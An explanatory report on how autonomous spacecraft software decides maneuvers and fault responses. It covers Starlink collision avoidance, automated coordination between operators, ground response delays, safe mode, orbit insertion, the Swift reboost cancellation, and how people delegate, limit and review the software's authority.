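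SpaceX detected the change with Stargaze, a system that uses the star trackers on its satellites to observe other objects. SmallSat News (2026) reports that the network has about 30,000 star trackers and makes about 30 million observations a day. Unmanned Airspace reports that the Starlink satellite reacted within an hour of the detection. *SpaceX unveils space traffic management system*, published by ISS Tracker, quotes SpaceX's argument that the response might have failed if it had required human approval.

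The encounter is good evidence for fast detection and screening, because a system that runs every eight hours might not have produced a warning in time. It is weaker evidence against human approval, because a person on duty could have reviewed the maneuver in the roughly four hours left.

The number of maneuvers is a better argument against having a person review each one. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each maneuver, 1,140 a day would take 95 hours, or about twelve eight-hour shifts. A large company could pay for that, but alarm fatigue would probably lead the reviewers to approve maneuvers out of habit, and their approval would then add little safety.

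### Two views of a low threshold

A Starlink satellite maneuvers when its calculated collision probability exceeds 3 in 10 million. The common industry threshold of 1 in 10,000 is about 330 times as high. SpaceX also applies criteria based on miss distance.

SpaceX used to move its satellites when the probability of a collision reached 1 in 100,000, and Space Intel Report reported 2,219 maneuvers in six months under that rule. The latest count is 93 times as high, but the danger has not necessarily grown as much, because the constellation is much larger and a lower threshold produces more maneuvers even if nothing else changes. De Selding's *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* made the same point about an earlier rise in 2025.

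SpaceX presents its low threshold as a precaution that places a considerable burden on the company. It also gives some protection against dilution. With a combined radius of 10 m and a position uncertainty of 2,000 m, the common threshold would not trigger a maneuver for any head-on collision, while a threshold of 3 in 10 million would trigger one for about 98 percent of them.

One objection is wasted fuel. If every conjunction were exactly at SpaceX's threshold, satellites would make about 3.3 million maneuvers to prevent one collision. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, argues that dodging harmless objects uses up fuel and shortens satellites' lives, according to Infobae's *Así esquiva Starlink la basura espacial* (2026). ERR's *Starlinki tehiskaaslased peavad pea iga nädal ohtude eest põiklema* reports that he also wants regulators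 to check before launch that satellites carry enough fuel for thousands of maneuvers.

Another objection is that frequent maneuvers make a satellite harder for others to predict. *Automating Maneuvers* (Newman and Hejduk, 2024) advises operators to share a planned maneuver 16 hours ahead. Screenings run every eight hours, so this allows for missing one. But a Starlink satellite in its working orbit typically maneuvers within about five hours of settling its plan, so it may have moved before another operator receives a screening that includes the maneuver.

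Better data from other operators could reduce the number of maneuvers. The ten objects that Starlink satellites dodged most often were all satellites, and together they caused 13,541 maneuvers. The Chinese satellite Tiantie Keji alone caused 1,809, about ten a day. More accurate forecasts of such satellites' paths would let SpaceX rule out a collision in many of these cases without moving its own satellites.

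### Does the remaining risk add up?

A maneuver lowers the chance of a collision but does not remove it. In *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026), Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, warns that a collision involving a working Starlink satellite is coming. According to Infobae, Lewis considers SpaceX's work excellent but assumes that each maneuver leaves a risk of about 1 in a million.

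Starlink satellites made 148,696 maneuvers in the six months before the latest report, which brings the total for the year to 355,848. The expected number of collisions is the number of maneuvers multiplied by the risk that each one leaves:

355,848 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.36 per year

If the risks are independent, this gives about a 30 percent chance of at least one collision in a year.

Lewis's figure for the risk remaining after a maneuver, 1 in a million, looks too high for SpaceX's current threshold of 3 in 10 million. A satellite that moved because its risk had reached the threshold, and ended up at Lewis's figure, would have increased its risk. The onboard software is supposed to keep searching until it finds a path with a risk below the threshold.

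The remaining risk could be much lower still. Like NASA, AIAA's *Orbital Safety Best Practices for Satellite Operators*, a guide that SpaceX and three other companies signed in May 2026, advises cutting the risk to about one-thirtieth of the threshold, though it says a smaller cut may be enough when the threshold is already low. The table compares the possibilities, including at a million maneuvers a year, a rate that SpaceX's forecasts suggest Starlink will pass from 2030.

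| Risk left by each maneuver | Expected collisions per year, at 355,848 maneuvers | At 1 million maneuvers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (Lewis's assumption) | 0.36 | 1 |
| 3 in 10 million (SpaceX's threshold) | 0.11 | 0.3 |
| About 1 in 100 million (one-thirtieth of the threshold) | 0.003 | 0.01 |

The answer therefore varies about a hundredfold depending on the average calculated risk after a maneuver, which cannot be determined from SpaceX's maneuver counts. SpaceX could largely settle the question by publishing that average.

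Lewis could still be right that a collision is coming, because the calculation leaves out the many conjunctions that stay below the threshold and debris too small to track. It also assumes that the other object stays on its predicted path. According to *100 000 Starlink и 1 млн Starmind AI* (2026), SpaceX in October counted about 164,000 conjunctions in six months in which the other satellite made an unannounced maneuver within four hours of closest approach. Most were probably harmless, but the calculation leaves out any that were dangerous.

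More satellites will make the problem harder. Sgobba points out that doubling the number of satellites in a band of orbits roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could meet. Starlink's growth alone would have a smaller effect, since SpaceX controls both satellites in many of those pairs. The number of pairs of one Starlink satellite and one from another operator would double if only Starlink doubled, and quadruple if the other fleets doubled too.

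### When both satellites move

Two satellites can each choose a safe maneuver and still collide. Suppose satellite A will pass 100 m below satellite B, and other traffic prevents either one from descending. A's software plans to climb 400 m, which would take it 300 m above B. B's software plans to climb 300 m, which would take it 400 m above A. Either maneuver would work by itself, but if both satellites climb, they arrive at the same height.

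The software in this example is working correctly. Each satellite has an accurate forecast of the other's old path but has no information about its new plan. Hejduk and colleagues conclude that two automated constellations with short planning times cannot safely share an orbit without a faster way to exchange plans. Even an agreement that only one will dodge is not enough, because the other might make a routine maneuver at the same moment.

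The danger has been compared to the 2009 collision between Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251, but the comparison is loose because Cosmos 2251 was defunct and could not maneuver.

Lewis would prefer to keep constellations in separate orbits, but admits that this is difficult commercially because the first company to arrive takes the best orbits. According to ERR, a Chinese constellation is planned for the same altitudes as Starlink.

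### ESA and the Aeolus encounter

Before automated coordination, operators had to agree by email or telephone whose satellite would move. In September 2019, this process nearly failed for Aeolus, a wind-measuring ESA satellite, and a Starlink satellite.

According to ESA, its specialists watched the collision probability rise for several days and contacted SpaceX, which told them it did not plan to move its satellite. The probability passed ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000 and reached about 1 in 1,000. ESA then raised Aeolus's orbit by about 350 m, half an orbit before the closest approach.

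SpaceX responded that it had last exchanged emails with the Aeolus team on August 28, when the estimated probability of a collision was about 1 in 50,000 and both sides agreed that neither satellite needed to maneuver. The estimate later rose to about 1 in 600. A bug in SpaceX's paging system kept the operator on duty from seeing the messages about the increase. SpaceX said that it would otherwise have worked with ESA to decide which satellite should maneuver.

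The two accounts are compatible. SpaceX declined to move its satellite when the risk was low, then missed the update that the risk had risen. ESA could not tell whether SpaceX was silent because it refused to move or because something had gone wrong, so ESA took responsibility for avoiding a collision.

ESA and SpaceX use their collision-probability thresholds differently. *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* (Oktenli, 2026) explains that a probability above 1 in 10,000 typically leads several ESA teams to start preparing a maneuver. They can still decide against it if new tracking data lower the risk. When a Starlink satellite crosses SpaceX's threshold, it maneuvers unless the estimate changes first.

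ESA's method gives people a chance to notice bad data or an unusual consequence, but it depends on operators receiving few alerts. The agency is therefore automating parts of the work through a project called CREAM. According to Space Daily, the project aims to automate conjunction assessment and maneuver planning, and to help operators make decisions and coordinate with each other. It has reached the stage of testing the ground system and planning a demonstration in orbit.

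### Starling's test of automated coordination

NASA needed a faster way to coordinate when it prepared Starling, a group of four small satellites that plan their own maneuvers. Their shared launch was originally going to take them to an altitude of 550 km, in the middle of the Starlink constellation. NASA negotiated a somewhat higher orbit, but the two fleets could still come close to each other, so NASA and SpaceX set up an experiment in coordinating them.

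The design centers on a screening service on the ground. When an operator submits a new predicted path, the service compares it with the latest paths from all the other participants and returns any warnings in less than a minute. The operator can submit a path just to explore it, ask the service to adopt it only if it causes no serious conjunction, or declare that the satellite will follow it whatever the result.

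The designers first wanted the service to accept only paths free of serious conjunctions. They dropped the idea because it would burden whichever operator submitted a path next. Operators who updated their forecasts often would have to maneuver more, and others could avoid maneuvering by waiting. Even a harmless update after a change in atmospheric drag might fail the check.

The designers also rejected a central authority that would order satellites to move, because it would need private details about every constellation and have to track every agreement between operators. Newman and Hejduk add that countries are building separate traffic centers and are unlikely to accept a single set of rules.

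The service instead keeps a public record of who has taken responsibility for each serious conjunction. The status starts as "none". An operator that commits to moving its satellite changes the status to "claimed", and the other operator should then stay on course. An operator that can't or won't move enters "refused". During the Aeolus encounter, ESA would have seen "none" and known that SpaceX had not committed to anything. Regulators could also use the record to check whether operators had followed their licenses.

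Operators can still behave unfairly under this system. If one operator must commit 24 hours before the closest approach and another can wait until 12 hours before, the faster operator can stay silent until the slower one has to move. Hejduk and colleagues leave it to licensing authorities to write guidance on sharing the work fairly.

For the experiment, NASA and SpaceX planned to use an artificially low risk threshold so that the system would have enough conjunctions to handle. People monitored the system and had kill switches, and staff were to handle any serious conjunctions by hand. Frequent software restarts on one Starling satellite delayed the experiment's start from January to May 2024.

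According to NASA, the method worked in flight. Starling used the screening service to accept responsibility for moving, then planned and carried out a maneuver without human help, which resolved a close approach with a Starlink satellite. NASA's project manager for the experiment said that SpaceX usually takes responsibility for moving, so the flight also tested the less common arrangement, in which the other operator's satellite moves.

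NASA describes one close approach between satellites that was resolved, which demonstrates each step of the process but not its reliability. A harder test would involve two large constellations with many conjunctions at once, and operators who disagreed about whose satellites should move.

SpaceX now runs the service and offers it free to all satellite operators. Its main weakness is incomplete participation. In 2026, Starlink satellites had conjunctions with about 650 maneuvering satellites from other operators, who shared predicted paths for only about half of them.

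### Separating risk from permission

In an essay for The Space Review, an online magazine, Oktenli argues that software which moves a satellite as soon as the collision probability crosses a threshold treats an estimate as a decision to act. The people who set the threshold may not have realized that they were also giving the software permission to move the satellite.

Oktenli proposes keeping three functions separate. The first estimates where the objects are and how uncertain those positions are. The second compares the possible responses, including the resources each would use and the risk that would remain. The third determines which maneuvers the software may start by itself and who can stop it.

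Under this proposal, a satellite could make small, reversible maneuvers on its own. Large orbit changes and maneuvers that would greatly disrupt the mission would need stronger evidence, coordination or new human approval. The software would also have less authority when its information got worse, for example if the data were old or another operator stopped responding. It could still request new observations or carry out the safest response people had approved for such a case.

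Starlink already does part of this. Its routine planning software isn't allowed to change maneuvers inside the 12-hour window, but its collision avoidance software still is. This limit depends only on time, whereas Oktenli's would also depend on the quality of the evidence.

The late-2025 encounter shows why reducing the software's authority could be difficult. Oktenli's proposal treats unpredictable maneuvers by the other satellite and a lack of information from its operator as reasons to limit the software, but in this encounter, which had both, staying on course was the dangerous choice. The proposal would work in such a case only if people had decided beforehand that a small dodge was the safest response to poor information. For a satellite with little fuel or an unreliable thruster, the safest response might be to stay on course and ask for more data.

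### Military maneuvers

A military satellite may have to respond to an object that is approaching it on purpose. *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, a June 2026 article in The Space Review, describes a hypothetical early warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit that has only seconds to evade a threat or use a countermeasure. The article argues that US Space Force doctrine does not specify who has authority over such a decision or who is accountable for it.

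Under one proposal, doctrine would define when a spacecraft may act alone, and engineers would build limits on its actions into the hardware and software. If jamming or delay made approval impossible, the spacecraft would keep a tamper-proof record of its decisions for commanders to review later.

The article overemphasizes the speed of light, which accounts for only about a quarter of a second of delay at that distance. Most of the delay would come from people interpreting the threat and getting approval, or from jamming. Letting a more junior officer approve an evasive maneuver, for instance, could reduce some of that delay without giving the satellite more authority.

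The article also treats evasion and countermeasures together, but a mistaken evasion wastes fuel and may create a new conjunction, while a mistaken countermeasure could start a conflict. According to CSIS's *Rethinking Rules of Engagement for Space*, the military's standing rules of engagement typically allow commanders to take the minimum immediate action needed for self-defense, and supplemental rules cover other uses of force. Commanders could separate the two by permitting automatic evasion under the standing rules and requiring a person to approve any countermeasure.

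*Decisions without deciders*, published in The Space Review in August 2026, mainly concerns software that allocates military communications and other services, but its recommendations also suit maneuvers. It calls for decision records that include what the system observed and how confident it was, the options it considered and their scores, and the software version in use. If an avoidance maneuver went wrong, investigators could then tell whether the problem was the satellite's choice or the data behind it.

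Civilian operators face a similar question about responsibility. In *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law*, Ormsbee (2025) uses a 2021 encounter between Starlink and OneWeb satellites to argue that international law has a gap on autonomous maneuvers.

### Who sets the rules?

Operators have written some rules themselves. Amazon Leo, Eutelsat, Iridium and SpaceX support a guide that the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics published in May 2026. According to the guide, a satellite passing through an occupied orbit creates the conjunction, so the operator already there should have more say in who moves. The guide does not require the passing satellite to maneuver, because the operator of a heavily automated constellation may prefer to move its own satellite.

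The guide also asks operators in low orbit to share predicted paths at least three times a day, including all planned maneuvers. Before a maneuver, they should check for new high-risk conjunctions over the 48 hours after the original close approach. If the risk is still above the threshold when they have to commit, they should carry out the maneuver as planned, because other operators will be expecting it.

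The International Organization for Standardization followed in June with *Space systems* (2026), a standard on identifying, evaluating and avoiding collisions. Neither document is binding unless a regulator or a contract requires it.

In the United States, the Department of Commerce is building the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS) to warn civilian operators of possible collisions. It had 70 pilot users with more than 11,345 satellites in August 2026, according to Oktenli. But its future is uncertain. FedScoop's *Space commerce official says TraCSS work continues despite budget uncertainty* reports that the administration requested $11 million for the responsible office for fiscal 2027, down from $52.5 million the year before. The office's director told Congress that work would continue, but had not settled whether the government or a contractor would own the system, or whether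 users would pay fees.

On July 22, the FCC voted unanimously to require satellite operators to share real-time tracking data, according to *Collisions in space are a growing concern* (Wattles, Scripps News, 2026). The Republican chair of the House Science Committee and its senior Democrat had urged the FCC to drop or change the rules, arguing that Congress never clearly gave it power over space safety. Many lawmakers want the Department of Commerce to have that role. The president of the Satellite Industry Association told Wattles that the situation was a "gray area".

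If operators follow the new rules, fewer satellites will maneuver unannounced. But the rules apply only to operators that need FCC approval, and SpaceX reports that Chinese and Russian operators often don't share their predicted paths or contact details. When SpaceX can't reach the other operator in a high-risk conjunction, it moves its own satellite.

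## What takes the place of ground intervention when it would come too late?

Operators usually have hours to respond to a conjunction, but they may have only minutes when a servicer is on its final approach. They can prevent a hazard from the ground only if the time until it occurs exceeds the response delay.

### The time-to-hazard test

A servicer 20 m from its target and closing at 0.1 m/s will make contact in 20 / 0.1, or 200 seconds, if nothing changes. A command that took effect after 199 seconds would pass the test but come too late for the servicer to stop before contact. With thrusters that slow it at 0.001 m/s², as in the earlier examples, the servicer needs 0.1² / (2 × 0.001), or 5 m, to stop. Braking therefore has to start within 150 seconds.

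The table compares three links, counting only the time for signals to travel or for contact to resume. Detection and human decisions add to these delays.

| Situation | Minimum delay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relay link with a 30-second round trip | 30 s | 120 s left to detect the problem and choose a response |
| Next contact in 60 minutes | 3,600 s | The servicer hits the target almost 57 minutes before contact resumes |
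| The same approach in orbit around Mars | 360–2,520 s | The servicer hits the target before a reply can arrive, even when Mars is closest |

The relay link helps only if controllers are already watching and have a command ready. A five-minute review, like the one assumed for the lunar repair rover, would take twice as long as the servicer has.

The type of fault also matters. If a thruster stuck open and pushed the servicer toward the target at 0.001 m/s², contact would come after 124 seconds. To stop in time, the servicer would have to shut the valve and start braking within 58 seconds. Over the relay link, people on the ground would have 28 seconds to notice the fault and act.

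The current design principles of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL, 2025) set a stricter test, requiring an onboard fault response to finish before the hazard would have occurred without it. The servicer needs 100 seconds to brake from 0.1 m/s, so it would have to start braking within 100 seconds of the fault. If it started at that limit, it would stop 5 m from the target.

Controllers can sometimes help a distant spacecraft more easily than a near one, because gaps in contact can delay them longer than distance does. If a battery will run flat in ten hours, controllers in contact with a Mars orbiter have time to respond, but a satellite in low orbit that has just begun a 24-hour contact gap must handle the fault on its own. But some faults develop too fast for controllers to help any distant spacecraft. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* gives the example of a valve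 on the Saturn probe Cassini that fails to close after raising the pressure in the fuel tanks. The pressure could become catastrophic before the first abnormal reading reached Earth.

Engineers allow a wide margin of time for the ground to respond. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995) calls for an onboard response if the ground can't practically provide one, or if the fault needs action within two weeks of detection. Ground controllers remain responsible for diagnosing the fault and returning the craft to normal operations.

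### Decisions that people make in advance

When ground intervention would come too late, people can still control an action by setting the conditions for it beforehand. For example, they might approve the plan "continue to 20 m if both navigation sensors agree, otherwise back away." They need to review the instruction to back away as carefully as the instruction to continue, because they may have no chance to correct it.

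Plans can also contain priorities instead of fixed branches. In the hypothetical Neptune mission that Castano and colleagues studied, scientists rank the observations they want. If the camera resets and one observation takes too long, the software keeps the observations that the mission can make only once and drops less important ones. The scientists have therefore settled the conflict in advance, as long as their ranking covers it.

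#### Limits and expiry

The authority delegated to software can be narrow. On ESA's asteroid probe Hera, controllers command the maneuvers, and the software adjusts them using the probe's own position estimates. According to Casasco, the plan also includes extra correction maneuvers with a planned size of zero, which the software can use where outside forces are likely to push the probe off its path. People still choose the route and when it can change.

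A cap on the size of each correction would limit the harm from a bad position estimate. With a cap of 1 cm/s, for example, one mistaken correction would move a craft about 36 m off course in an hour, if gravity had little effect on the error.

Permission should also expire, because the information it is based on goes out of date. ESA's studies for EnVision, a planned Venus orbiter, suggest that software could manage aerobraking for seven to nine days without intervention from the ground. Permission that lasted longer would mean relying on the software for longer than the studies support.

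The expiry of a permission can be dangerous if it interrupts an action. If the servicer's permission ran out 20 m from its target and the software switched off the thrusters, the servicer would coast into the target. Expiry would be safer if it prevented the next stage of the approach from starting or triggered a planned retreat.

#### Hold points and go/no-go decisions

A hold point is a place where a spacecraft waits for approval to continue. Controllers can then make a go/no-go decision by checking whether the craft meets the conditions for the next stage. They might check that its navigation sensors agree, that its backup thrusters work, and that it has enough propellant both to finish the approach and to abandon it.

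This helps only if the craft can wait safely. A servicer might be holding directly behind its target in low orbit when its thrusters fail, leaving it drifting away from the target at an unnoticed 5 mm/s. The standard equations for relative motion predict that after 60 minutes it would be about 64 m ahead of its hold point, because the slight braking puts it on a lower, faster orbit. A hold point 20 m behind the target would therefore be too close for a one-hour contact gap. With a hold point at 100 m, the servicer would still be about 40 m from the target when the gap ended.

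Approval at a hold point also covers everything that must happen before the next one. If a stage takes 200 seconds and the response delay is an hour, a "go" gives the software permission to handle every fault in that stage.

#### Actions reserved for people

Some actions can wait for a person and are serious enough to justify the delay. For orbital data centers, Turyshev recommends requiring two people or two separate authorities to approve a deorbit, a broad power shutdown, the replacement of master security keys, or a software change across the whole cluster. This protects against a mistaken operator or a stolen password.

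Failing to act can also be irreversible, so irreversibility alone is not a good reason to reserve an action for human approval. A planetary orbiter that misses its braking burn, for example, may never get another chance to enter orbit. People therefore have to approve such a burn in advance.

### What happens on board during a fault

Most spacecraft handle faults with a system called fault detection, isolation and recovery. A monitor compares a measurement with a threshold and usually counts how many consecutive readings cross it. If the count reaches a set number, the monitor requests a response, which isolates the faulty part and restores the function it provided.

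Requiring several bad readings in a row filters out stray ones but delays the response. If the servicer's monitor takes one reading per second and needs five bad ones, the servicer moves 0.5 m closer before any response begins. If 1 percent of readings are wrong at random, the chance that five in a row are wrong is 1 in 10 billion. But a steady sensor error, like the one on DART, would make all five wrong, so counting offers no protection against it.

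JPL's 1995 practice calls for two independent detections before a response with severe consequences if one faulty sensor could trigger it by mistake. JPL's current principles also limit responses to real threats, because reacting to merely disappointing performance could interrupt the mission or switch to uncalibrated equipment.

Morgan describes how Cassini would handle a short circuit in one of its three nuclear generators:

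1. The power system detects a voltage drop that lasts longer than the set time.
2. It electrically isolates all three generators and switches off nonessential equipment.
3. It restores the voltage, turns on essential equipment, including the main computer, and sets flags that record what happened.
4. The computer reads the flags and reconnects the two healthy generators.
5. The computer puts the spacecraft into safe mode.

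The power system has to act first because the main computer may have lost power too. Afterward, the spacecraft is stable, but people still have to find out why the generator failed and decide what to switch back on.

#### Safe mode and lost contact

Safe mode usually cancels the current command sequence, turns off nonessential equipment, points the spacecraft to keep its temperature safe, and switches to an antenna that needs less precise pointing. If these goals conflict, JPL's 1995 practice puts protecting the hardware first, receiving commands second and transmitting third, since a spacecraft that can receive but not transmit can still accept corrective commands.

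JPL says a spacecraft should typically be able to stay in safe mode for 14 days. The length depends on the mission, but one missed contact should not create an emergency. The spacecraft must also be able to respond to another fault while it waits, since an operator's mistake may have caused the first one.

A spacecraft also needs a way to respond when it stops receiving commands. Cassini had a timer that restarted whenever a command arrived. If several days passed without one, the software treated this as a radio link fault. It entered safe mode, turned the main antenna toward the Sun, and gave controllers 15 hours to make contact. Earth always appears fairly close to the Sun from Saturn, so the antenna would also point roughly toward Earth. If no command arrived in that time, the software tried different combinations of radio equipment and antennas, with waits of five to seven hours, and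 repeated the process until a command got through.

Most fault responses eventually stop, so that a false alarm can't keep a spacecraft reconfiguring itself forever. But the response to lost contact has to continue, because if it stopped, people might have no way to regain control.

### Retreat, drift and safe mode near a target

A general-purpose safe mode can be dangerous during an approach because it keeps the batteries charged and the antenna pointed at Earth but does not steer the spacecraft away from its target. Suppose the servicer is closing at 0.1 m/s when its range sensor fails 20 m from the target. After five seconds of bad readings, it is 19.5 m away. If it then enters safe mode and stops using its thrusters, it will hit the target 195 seconds later.

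Braking to a stop would leave the servicer 14.5 m from the target with no sensor to help it hold that distance. A better response is to keep firing the braking thrusters for another 100 seconds. The servicer would then be 19.5 m away again and moving away from the target at 0.1 m/s. It could do this without measuring the range, as long as its orientation data were still correct.

The servicer can enter safe mode once it is on a path that will not bring it back to the target. If the thrusters fail as well, only a passively safe approach path will prevent a collision.

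The correct order of responses therefore depends on the phase of the mission. Engineers can represent the phases as a state machine, which allows only certain responses in each phase and defines how the craft moves between phases. *State Machine Fault Protection for Autonomous Proximity Operations* (Schulte and Spencer, 2017) applies this design to spacecraft working close together.

#### Nauka

A retreat can cause an accident if it starts in the wrong phase, as happened at the International Space Station on July 29, 2021. The Russian laboratory module Nauka fired its thrusters about three hours after docking and, because it was attached, turned the whole station. Vladimir Solovyov, flight director for the Russian part of the station, said a brief software failure had caused a command to withdraw to be carried out by mistake.

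Nauka could receive commands only by direct link from ground stations in Russia, and the next pass over them was more than an hour away. Controllers instead countered the station's rotation with thrusters on another Russian module, Zvezda, and on a docked Progress cargo ship. According to NASA, the station had no control of its orientation for about 45 minutes. The agency first reported a rotation of 45 degrees, but Zebulon Scoville, the NASA flight director on duty, later put the total at about 540 degrees, or one and a half turns.

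The station was in nearly continuous contact with Earth through relay satellites, but the faulty module had a slower link. People could still help because they had a second set of thrusters on the faster link. A free-flying module with the same fault would have had no such help. Because the response delay can differ between parts of the same vehicle, a safety analysis has to use the delay for the part that might fail.

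### When stopping is the hazard

A spacecraft arriving at a planet has to slow down enough for the planet's gravity to capture it. If it stops its engine too early, it flies past. The Cassini spacecraft faced this problem when it reached Saturn in 2004.

The burn was planned to last 96 minutes. Signals took well over an hour to reach Earth, so a reply to any fault would have arrived more than two hours after it occurred, when the burn should already have ended. In FlightGlobal's *Spacecraft and its probe Huygens due to enter orbit on 1 July*, the planetary scientist Andrew Coates said that 78 of the 96 minutes were crucial for slowing the craft. The rest would put it on its planned route.

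Engineers therefore reversed the usual priorities for critical events such as orbit insertion. JPL's 1995 practice, which lists Cassini among the missions that used it, puts completing the event ahead of the spacecraft's safety until the event is over. If a fault response would interfere with the burn, the critical sequence waits for the response to finish and then continues, whereas an ordinary sequence canceled by a fault response stays canceled until people restart it.

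On the day of the burn, Julie Webster, the lead vehicle engineer, told reporters that the spacecraft needed no help from the ground. If a fault occurred, the software would isolate it, identify the cause, fix it and continue the burn, according to Spaceflight Now.

Continuing despite a warning is justified when stopping would put more at risk. Suppose a temperature warning means a 20 percent chance that continuing will destroy the engine. During a routine course correction, operators would stop and investigate, because they could try again the following week. Early in the burn at Saturn, stopping for good would almost certainly lose the mission, so it would be better to continue with an 80 percent chance of success.

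False alarms are also more dangerous during an orbit insertion burn, because an unnecessary interruption could make the spacecraft miss its orbit. JPL therefore allows engineers to switch off selected monitors or responses during critical events, although the spacecraft may then ignore a real fault. Engineers have to decide for each monitor whether the fault it detects is more likely to ruin the burn than a false alarm is.

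A spacecraft can continue a burn while shutting down equipment the burn doesn't need. In one of the Neptune scenarios by Castano and colleagues, a spacecraft is taking pictures during an engine burn when its power use rises unexpectedly. The fault software stops the pictures, lets the burn continue and reschedules the observation. Engineers can prepare for this by listing which equipment the burn needs and which it can do without.

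The priorities change again when the burn ends. JPL's current principles require orbit insertion to leave the spacecraft in a safe state that needs no urgent commands, which gives people time to take over.

Stopping a burn early doesn't always end a mission. Mercury still captured BepiColombo after about 77 percent of the intended change in velocity. If Cassini's burn had ended at the same fraction, it would have fallen just short of the 78 minutes it needed. How much of a burn a mission can lose depends on its trajectory, so one mission can't simply copy another's rule about whether to continue.

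NASA's Juno probe shows how the choice changes once a spacecraft is in orbit. In October 2016, mission managers postponed a main-engine burn that would have shortened Juno's orbit around Jupiter from 53.4 to 14 days, because two propulsion valves were not operating normally. JPL's *Juno Spacecraft in Safe Mode for Latest Jupiter Flyby* reports that a separate problem then put the probe into safe mode before a close pass. Juno lost observations, but Jupiter's gravity kept it in orbit without thrust. The same was true in 2025, when Juno entered safe mode twice around its 71st close pass, according to SwRI's *NASA’s Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode*.

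### Calling off the Swift boost

People had much more time to decide in 2026, when NASA and Katalyst Space abandoned an attempt to save the Neil Gehrels Swift Observatory, a space telescope that studies gamma-ray bursts. Drag from the upper atmosphere was lowering Swift's orbit. Katalyst's LINK spacecraft, which launched on July 3, was supposed to grab the telescope and raise it. Swift had no fittings designed for this.

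NASA attributed the cancellation to an "attitude control issue", meaning that LINK had trouble controlling its orientation. Kieran Wilson, the mission's principal investigator, later said that a power switch for one of LINK's reaction wheels failed about a week after launch. In The Space Review's *Learning from a satellite servicing mission’s failure* (2026), Katalyst's chief executive, Ghonhee Lee, said that the wheels themselves had not malfunctioned. The flight software, control system and hardware had interacted in a way that ground tests had not revealed, and the power electronics overheated.

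Katalyst changed the software and its procedures to prevent a repeat. Then a thruster valve stopped responding and LINK began to spin, which caused another power switch to fail, according to Wilson in SpacePolicyOnline's *Swift Rescue Mission May Not Have Succeeded, But No Regrets* (2026). That left LINK with one usable wheel out of three.

Engineers used the thrusters to regain control. SpacePolicyOnline's *No-Go for Katalyst’s Reboost of NASA’s Swift Observatory* (2026) reports that the spin slowed from 9 degrees per second in late July to 1.47 on August 5. Katalyst sent new control software on August 11. But the recovery had used so much propellant that LINK could no longer meaningfully raise Swift's orbit, and Lee also worried about whether it could grab the telescope effectively.

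After about two weeks of deliberation, NASA and Katalyst jointly decided to call off the attempt to boost the Swift observatory, and they announced the decision on August 19. They still hoped to bring LINK close enough to test its sensors, but it never completed the rendezvous. Wilson largely blamed the loss of the wheels. On September 23, he expected LINK to fall back into the atmosphere within about a day. Aerospace America's *NASA calls off Swift observatory boost attempt, citing control issue* reports that NASA had no plans for another attempt.

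This no-go decision, made well before contact, easily passed the time-to-hazard test because LINK was still far from Swift and the telescope was not expected to reenter for months. If the valve had failed beside the telescope, people could not have taken two weeks to decide. At 9 degrees per second, a gripper 2 m from the spin axis would move at about 0.31 m/s, three times the servicer's closing speed in the example. The faulty valve might also have prevented a controlled retreat, leaving passive safety as the main protection.

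The decision was easier because LINK had too little propellant to achieve its purpose. It would have been harder if a partial boost had still been possible, because Swift was going to be lost anyway and operators may feel pressure to accept more risk in such a case. Setting limits before launch, such as a minimum amount of propellant and a minimum number of working wheels, would help them resist that pressure. The team could still change a limit, but it would have to explain why.

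### Review after the event

After an autonomous fault response, JPL's current principles require the spacecraft to report the basic status of that response without waiting for a request. They also advise controllers not to command a stable spacecraft until they understand what happened and have a recovery plan, because a hasty command could make things worse.

According to the 1995 practice, controllers need records of the spacecraft's configuration, which fault monitors and responses were switched on, which ones activated, and when. The value that triggered each response is also useful. Even a disabled monitor should report whether it would have detected a fault, so people can judge whether disabling it was wise. The spacecraft has to store these records where a loss of power or a later response won't erase them.

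Near misses belong in the record too. If a response starts after ten consecutive bad readings and the highest count so far is eight, a list of responses would not show how close the spacecraft came to triggering one. Engineers call the highest value a high-water mark, and they can use it to investigate a developing fault or to adjust a monitor that is too sensitive.

Successful recoveries can hide problems. In another Neptune scenario, the camera resets while the spacecraft is mapping Triton, and the software rearranges the remaining images to cover as much of the surface as possible. Scientists might receive a nearly complete map and overlook the reset. If the camera resets on every pass, it may be failing. Reviewers therefore have to check both the result and how often the software needed to recover.

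#### Widening and withdrawing authority

People can use these reviews to decide what the software may do next. Ramses, ESA's planned mission to the asteroid Apophis, will spend its first week after arrival under ground control while the team checks the spacecraft. Casasco explains that autonomous navigation must then take over because the spacecraft will need to maneuver too often for the ground to direct it each time. The team will have limited time for the review because Apophis passes closest to Earth soon after the spacecraft arrives.

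For software updates on a group of spacecraft, Turyshev recommends starting with one noncritical unit, observing it for a set period, and then expanding to one isolated group at a time. If temperatures, power use or error rates go outside their limits, the system automatically returns to the old version. A faulty update can still damage the first unit, but it is less likely to disable all the units at once.

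Controllers also need to be able to withdraw authority quickly. JPL's current principles call for fault settings that the ground can change without restarting the computer and that the spacecraft can't change back by itself. This stops software from restoring a response that people have disabled, but it can also leave a necessary protection off if they forget about it. Each temporary change therefore needs an owner and a review date.

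Taking control away from the software doesn't shorten the response delay. If the Ramses team lost confidence in the autonomous navigation, it could not direct the same close operations from Earth. The spacecraft would have to move farther from the asteroid or follow a slower plan, so that hazards develop slowly enough for people to respond.

#### Oversight without a veto

At the highest level of autonomy defined by Baker and Phillips, ground operators check on the system only occasionally. When nobody can stop an action in time, these checks count as oversight only if people can change the conditions for the next action and someone is responsible for doing so.

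Reviewing decisions afterward works best for actions that happen often. If a satellite makes an unnecessary avoidance maneuver, its operators can adjust the software before the next conjunction. But orbit insertion happens once per mission, so a later review can't correct the decision, and nearly all effective oversight has to come beforehand.

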